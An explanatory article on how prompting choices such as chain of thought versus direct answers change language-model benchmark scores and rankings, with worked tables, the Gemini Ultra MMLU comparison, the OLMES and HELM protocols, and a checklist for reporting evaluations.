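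Probing a model's hidden states does not easily show whether it reasoned its way to a direct answer. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) suggests that on simple tasks, early hidden states may contain the rough content of the answer through pattern matching alone. An answer that a probe detects before the model writes anything may therefore come from recall.

Problems such as arithmetic with random numbers give better evidence, because a model is unlikely to have seen the answers and the researcher can vary the number of steps. If direct accuracy stays well above chance as the steps increase, the model is probably not recalling the answers. *ACCORD* varies the number of steps in commonsense questions, but its false statements make a low score hard to interpret.

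## How should models be compared when the prompt changes the score?

On CommonsenseQA, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3 175B scored higher than PaLM 540B when both models answered directly, but lower when both reasoned before answering. Any claim about which model is better on this benchmark therefore needs to specify the prompting method.

### When the ranking depends on the setting

The table gives both models' accuracy in percent, with the CoT gap in the last column and GPT-3's lead over PaLM in the last row.

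| | Direct | Chain of thought | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 79.5 | 73.5 | −6.0 |
| PaLM 540B | 78.1 | 79.9 | +1.8 |
| GPT-3's lead | +1.4 | −6.4 | |

The difference between the two models' gaps is called the interaction. It measures how differently they respond to reasoning first:

interaction = PaLM's gap − GPT-3's gap = 1.8 − (−6.0) = 7.8 points.

If the interaction were zero, reasoning would change both scores by the same amount and the setting would not affect the comparison. More generally, suppose model A leads model B by d points with direct answers, and B's gap is I points higher than A's. Then

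A's lead with chain of thought = d − I,

so the ranking reverses whenever I is larger than d.

If the test used the usual 1,221 questions, sampling noise could not easily produce an interaction of 7.8 points, however many answers flipped. GPT-3's lead with direct answers is only about 17 questions and could be chance. These results show that PaLM did better when both models used chain of thought, but they are weak evidence that GPT-3 is better at answering directly.

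The interaction also depends on the particular chain-of-thought prompt. Wei and colleagues wrote the worked examples by hand and gave every model the same ones. When they tested LaMDA 137B on judging sentences about sport, it scored 85.8, 75.4 and 81.1 percent with examples by three writers. Other examples could have made the difference between GPT-3 and PaLM larger or smaller.

The comparison becomes harder to interpret if one model answers directly and the other reasons first. There are four ways to pair the scores:

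| GPT-3 175B | PaLM 540B | PaLM's lead |
|---|---|---|
| direct, 79.5 | direct, 78.1 | −1.4 |
| chain of thought, 73.5 | chain of thought, 79.9 | +6.4 |
| direct, 79.5 | chain of thought, 79.9 | +0.4 |
| chain of thought, 73.5 | direct, 78.1 | +4.6 |

A mixed comparison combines the difference between the models with the effect of the setting. PaLM trails by 1.4 points when both models answer directly, but chain-of-thought prompting raises its score by 1.8, which gives it the 0.4-point lead in the third row. A reader who saw only the 0.4 could not work out either of the other numbers.

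Sprague and colleagues found a similar reversal between two later models. With direct answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 82.9 percent and Claude 3 Haiku 79.0. With chain of thought, Gemini scored 79.9 and Haiku 80.6, so the interaction is 1.6 − (−3.0), or 4.6 points. But Haiku's chain-of-thought lead is only about nine questions, and the marking program could not read 2.6 percent of Gemini's chain-of-thought replies. Correcting for those replies would raise Gemini's score to about 82.0 percent. Haiku would then stay ahead only if more than about 1.7 percent of its replies were also unreadable.

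Reversals like this were uncommon in the same tests. The 14 models form 91 pairs, two of which tied with direct answers. Of the other 89, six changed order with chain of thought. Those six pairs had been at most 4 points apart with direct answers, and four of them included a Gemini model. On CommonsenseQA, the choice of prompt seems to affect the ranking mainly when two models are already close.

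### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 in 2023

The 2023 launch of Google's Gemini Ultra included a mixed comparison. In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) announced that the model had scored 90.0 percent on MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts on it. They credited a new approach to the benchmark that let the model think more carefully, but did not describe the approach.

The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), explains the method:

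1. The model writes several chains of thought for a question, for example 32.
2. If enough of them agree on an answer, the program takes that answer. The researchers set the threshold using separate validation questions.
3. If too few agree, the program takes the model's direct answer instead.

The text of the report compares the 90.04 percent from this method with a previous best of 86.4. That earlier score was GPT-4's with five worked examples and no chain of thought. The report's table of results also includes the matching scores, in percent:

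| Setting | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Ultra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 83.7 | 86.4 | −2.7 |
| 32 chains of thought | 90.04 | 87.29 | +2.75 |
| Ultra with 32 chains, GPT-4 with five examples | 90.04 | 86.4 | +3.64 |

Gemini Ultra scored higher than GPT-4 when both models used the new method and lower when neither did. The new method added 6.3 points to Ultra's score and 0.9 to GPT-4's, a difference of about 5.5 points. Ultra passed the human expert score of 89.8 percent only with the new method.

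The mixed comparison made an even bigger difference for the smaller Gemini Pro. With eight chains of thought, it scored 79.1 percent, 9 points above the 70 percent that GPT-3.5 scored with five examples. With five examples, Gemini Pro scored 71.8 percent, less than 2 points ahead of GPT-3.5. Google published its own models' scores in both settings, which let readers such as the blogger thezvi notice that Ultra had the weaker baseline and gained more from the new method.

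### Finding the reason for a gap

Two models can have the same gap between their direct-answer and chain-of-thought scores for different reasons. One may recall useful facts as it writes, while the other may only get better at finding the right letter. The table lists five possible reasons and a test for each.

| Possible reason | Extra test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has knowledge that it does not use when it answers directly | Have it list relevant facts without choosing an option, then add them to a direct-answer prompt | Direct accuracy rises most of the way to chain-of-thought accuracy |
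| Weak symbol binding | Ask lettered questions that contain their own answer, and reorder the options | The model names the answer in words but gives the wrong letter, or its choice changes with the order |
| The questions need several dependent steps | Compare similar questions with different numbers of steps | The gap grows with the number of steps, even with the facts supplied |
| Training favoured one format | Train every model briefly on the task in both settings, then test again | The gap shrinks |
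| Reasoning spoils right answers | Stop the reasoning at several points and require an answer each time | Answers that were right early on become wrong |

Putting the relevant facts in the prompt helps to distinguish gains from recalling those facts from gains from multi-step reasoning. If chain-of-thought helps a model only by making it recall facts, the gap between its chain-of-thought and direct-answer scores should almost disappear once the facts are supplied. In the StrategyQA tests by Wan and colleagues, a gap of 3 to 7 points remained, and it was wider than before for two of the three models, so recall cannot fully explain the gain in those tests.

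On maths problems, Wei and colleagues ran controls in which the model wrote a row of dots before the answer or an explanation after it. These controls can test whether the reasoning text itself produces a gain. The researchers also ran them on some commonsense tasks. The table gives LaMDA 137B's accuracy in percent.

| Task | Direct | Dots first | Explanation after the answer | Chain of thought |
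|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentences about sport | 59.5 | 61.6 | 63.0 | 85.8 |
| Working out dates | 21.5 | 21.3 | 20.9 | 26.8 |

Neither control came close to the chain-of-thought score on the sport task, so most of that 26-point gain depended on what the model wrote before it answered. The controls cannot show whether the text helped by supplying facts or by linking them. A researcher would need to supply the facts or vary the number of steps to find out.

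A quick check for weak symbol binding is to count how often a model picks each letter. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023) found that on MMLU, Gemini Pro chose D far more often than the other options, while other models' choices were more balanced. A skew like this suggests that some errors come from the multiple-choice format. An even spread does not rule the problem out, because a model could connect options with the wrong letters without preferring any one letter.

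The effects of training are harder to test for. One model may score higher because it has been trained more on a benchmark's type of question, even if its general ability is no better. Train-before-test tries to remove this advantage by training every model on the task before comparing them. However, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that the result can depend heavily on the training data, especially for reasoning tasks. MMLU's training questions, for example, focus on reading comprehension, while its test questions cover general knowledge. The paper proposes a version that uses reinforcement learning and needs no separate training set.

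When training closes a gap, as it did for the models that Duan and colleagues trained to answer immediately, the model may have learned more than the format. A researcher could check by testing the trained model on another benchmark with the same format. An improvement that comes only from learning the format should carry over.

Stopping the reasoning early can show where a model switches from a right answer to a wrong one. Suppose a model answers the toy car question with the child's room when stopped after one sentence, but with the house after four. The later sentences probably changed its answer, although a researcher should repeat the test to rule out chance. If the full reasoning supports the child's room but the program records the house, either the model gave the wrong final letter or the program marked it incorrectly.

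Several of these effects can occur together, as when reasoning helps a model find the right letter on some questions but turns right answers into wrong ones on others. GPT-3's 6-point loss in Wei and colleagues' results could be such a mixture. Its high direct score suggests that symbol binding was not a serious problem, and damage from reasoning seems a likely cause of the loss, but the two accuracies are not enough to confirm this.

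### One protocol for every model

Researchers disagree about which setting to use for comparisons. Some say every model should get the same prompt, worked examples and marking rule. A difference between two scores then cannot come from one team trying harder to find a good prompt, and other researchers can repeat the test.

In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) collected published scores that had been measured without a common protocol. The scores below are percentages on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The Hugging Face leaderboard used cloze scoring, while the Llama 3 model card scored answer letters.

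| Model | Hugging Face leaderboard | Llama 3 model card | OLMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 59.4 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.2 | 78.6 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3 8B's lead | 0.8 | 11.0 | 12.0 |

Llama 2 and Llama 3 have almost equal scores on the leaderboard but differ by 11 points on the model card. A reader who compared Llama 2's model card score with Llama 3's leaderboard score would conclude that the older model was better.

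OLMES is a public standard for ten multiple-choice benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA, PIQA, Social IQa and WinoGrande. It specifies:

- the questions to use, which for CommonsenseQA are the 1,221 in the validation set
- the exact prompt, which for most benchmarks begins with "Question:" and ends with "Answer:"
- five worked examples, chosen by hand from the training questions so that the right answers are spread over the letters
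- the rule for combining token probabilities under cloze scoring, which for CommonsenseQA is unconditional normalisation

The OLMES standard puts a space before each letter in the list of choices, so that the token there matches the one the model must produce as its answer. Most models treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space.

Gu and colleagues chose the cloze rules by testing 15 models. On CommonsenseQA, unconditional normalisation was the best rule for 8 of them. Using it for all 15 lowered scores by an average of only 0.6 points compared with choosing the best rule for each model.

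Gu and colleagues designed the standard for base models, and in both of its formats the model answers without reasoning first. The standard makes direct scores easier to compare, but it does not specify how to prompt for a chain of thought or how to extract the answer from one.

Models given the same prompt may still differ in how much they reason before answering. HELM, an evaluation framework from Stanford University, commonly reports scores from a prompt with no worked examples and no request for a chain of thought. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared this prompt with others on seven benchmarks of science, maths and medicine. With the HELM prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons by default, averaged 70.9 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 64.8 percent. When the prompt asked for a chain of thought, they averaged 72.7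 and 69.4 percent, and o3-mini's lead fell from 6.1 to 3.3 points. Part of the original lead probably arose because Claude reasoned less than o3-mini, or not at all, when the prompt did not ask for it.

### Each model's best setting

Another position is that each model should be compared in the setting where it scores highest. A low score can come from a bad prompt, and a model that answers a question correctly under any reasonable prompt is evidently able to answer it. Wei and colleagues argued similarly when they described scores from standard prompting as a lower limit on what a model can do.

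Aali and colleagues offer the most direct evidence for this position. They tested six models with HELM's prompt, two simple alternatives (one with chain of thought), and two methods that search automatically for good prompts. With the best prompt for each model, accuracy was 6 points higher on average than with HELM's, and the rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen3 4B scored 44.9 percent with HELM's prompt, while Llama 3.3 70B, which has about 18 times as many parameters, scored 64.7 percent. With their best prompts, they scored 68.6 and 68.5 percent, respectively.

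Most of the improvement came from chain of thought, which alone raised the average over all models and benchmarks from 61.4 to 66.2 percent. The two search methods together averaged only 66.3 percent. However, these benchmarks contain many calculations, and none tests everyday commonsense. On CommonsenseQA, where chain of thought usually changes the score little and often lowers it, many models would do best with a direct answer.

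Choosing the setting with the highest score tends to overstate a model's accuracy. Suppose a model is equally accurate in two settings, and the standard error of the gap is 0.95 points. The higher of the two measured scores will be too high by about 0.4 × 0.95, or 0.4 points, on average, because choosing the higher score favours the setting that benefited from chance. The bias grows with the number of settings. A team that tries 20 prompts on its own model and two on a competitor's will therefore favour its own model even if no prompt is better than another.

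A researcher can avoid this bias by choosing the setting on one set of questions and measuring accuracy on another. Aali and colleagues did this when they used search methods to pick worked examples. But they calculated their 6-point figure from each model's highest test score, so it may be slightly too large. Chain of thought alone, with no choice between methods, beat HELM's prompt by 5.7 points.

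The effort spent looking for a good prompt is harder to equalise. Wei and colleagues describe a preliminary test in which models had to reverse a list of five items. Two of the researchers failed to write a chain-of-thought prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly. A model's "best" score can therefore depend on who looked for the prompt and how long they tried.

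Some evaluations combine a fixed protocol with a limited choice of formats. OLMES tests each model with both answer letters and cloze scoring and keeps the higher score, so that small models that struggle to link letters to answers can be compared with larger ones. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of open models, follows this practice. OLMES specifies the two formats in advance, so evaluators cannot keep trying formats until a favourite model wins. Lee and colleagues, who choose the format separately for each question, propose having a group of models vote on it and using the result for models outside the group, so that a new model's own results do not influence the choice.

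### The setting in which people will use the model

A company choosing a model usually cares more about how the model will perform in a particular product than about its highest possible score. If the product has to sort messages into categories immediately, the direct-answer score is more relevant. If users will ask for advice and read the model's explanation, the chain-of-thought score is closer to what they will experience.

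Vendrow and colleagues used a version of this approach in early 2025. They asked ordinary models to think step by step but left out the instruction for models trained to reason, such as OpenAI's o1 series and DeepSeek-R1. In its guide, OpenAI advised against asking o1 for a chain of thought. The prompts differed, but every model could reason before answering. This suited a study of how reliably models answer simple questions under good conditions, but it would not suit a study of what models can do without written reasoning.

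Cost also matters when a model is deployed. Suppose chain of thought raises accuracy by 2 points and adds 0.1 cents to the cost of each question. That is one more right answer per 50 questions, at a cost of 5 cents. This price may be low for medical advice but high for sorting advertisements. On a benchmark where chain of thought lowers accuracy, direct answering is both cheaper and more accurate.

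The weakness of this position is that one model can have many uses. A ranking made for message sorting is little help in choosing a model to give advice, and a public leaderboard cannot cover every product. CommonsenseQA's format also differs from most uses, since people rarely give a model five options when they ask about everyday life. A company would learn more from testing models on its own tasks.

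These positions suit different purposes. A fixed protocol is best for repeatable comparisons, searching for the best setting helps show what a model can do, and a realistic setting helps someone decide whether to use it. A researcher who publishes both scores for every model, with the details of each test, lets readers apply whichever position fits their purpose. The 2025 evaluations described here use different approaches. HELM usually uses a fixed prompt, the OLMo 2 developers take the better of two formats, and Vendrow and colleagues adapted the prompt to the type of model.

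### Giving direct answers the same computation

A model that writes 200 tokens of reasoning does far more computation than one that answers with a single letter. Sprague and colleagues suggest matching that computation by combining the direct answers to several prompts.

We can estimate how many direct answers this would allow. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it reads or writes. Suppose the question and options take up 80 tokens, a direct reply takes 5, and a chain of thought with its answer takes 200. Then

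(80 + 200) / (80 + 5) ≈ 3.3,

so one chain of thought uses about as much computation as three direct answers. If a thinking mode writes 2,000 tokens, the figure rises to about 24.

A researcher can reword the instruction or reorder the options between runs, then take the option the model picks most often. Repeating the identical question three times would produce the same answer under greedy decoding. Reordering also reduces the effect of any bias toward one answer letter.

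A majority vote across prompts helps more when the model makes different mistakes under each prompt. If each direct answer is right 80 percent of the time and the mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right at least 89.6 percent of the time. If the model makes the same mistakes under every prompt, the vote stays at 80 percent. Real models probably fall between these two figures, and closer to 80 percent when they are confident in a wrong association.

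Suppose a single direct answer scores 80 percent, chain of thought scores 82 percent, and a vote among direct answers using the same computation as chain of thought scores 81.5 percent. Chain of thought beats the single answer by 2 points but the vote by only half a point. On CommonsenseQA, where any gain over a single direct answer is often this small, an equal-computation test could remove the apparent benefit of reasoning. It is unlikely to remove a 50-point gain on GSM8K, because separate direct answers cannot pass intermediate results to one another.

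Someone choosing a model may care more about price or delay than computation. A model can generate three direct answers in parallel almost as quickly as one, but it has to write its reasoning one token at a time. However, setting up several prompts and a vote takes extra work, and many users will only send one prompt. For them, comparing one direct answer with one chain of thought is more realistic, though the difference in scores doesn't measure what reasoning adds beyond extra computation.

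The same principle applies when only one model gets several attempts. A score from 32 chains of thought should be compared with a competitor's score from 32 chains, or from direct answers using similar total compute.

### What a report of scores should state

For every model in a comparison, a report should give:

- the exact model version, its thinking mode or effort setting, and whether it wrote any reasoning in the direct-answer test
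- the full prompts, including the worked examples and the format of the options
- the benchmark split and the number of questions
- the marking rule, the share of unreadable replies in each setting, and how the researchers counted them
- accuracy in both settings, with the number of questions that flipped in each direction
- the number of replies per question, how the program combined them, and the average number of tokens
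- how many settings the researchers tried, and which questions they used to choose between them
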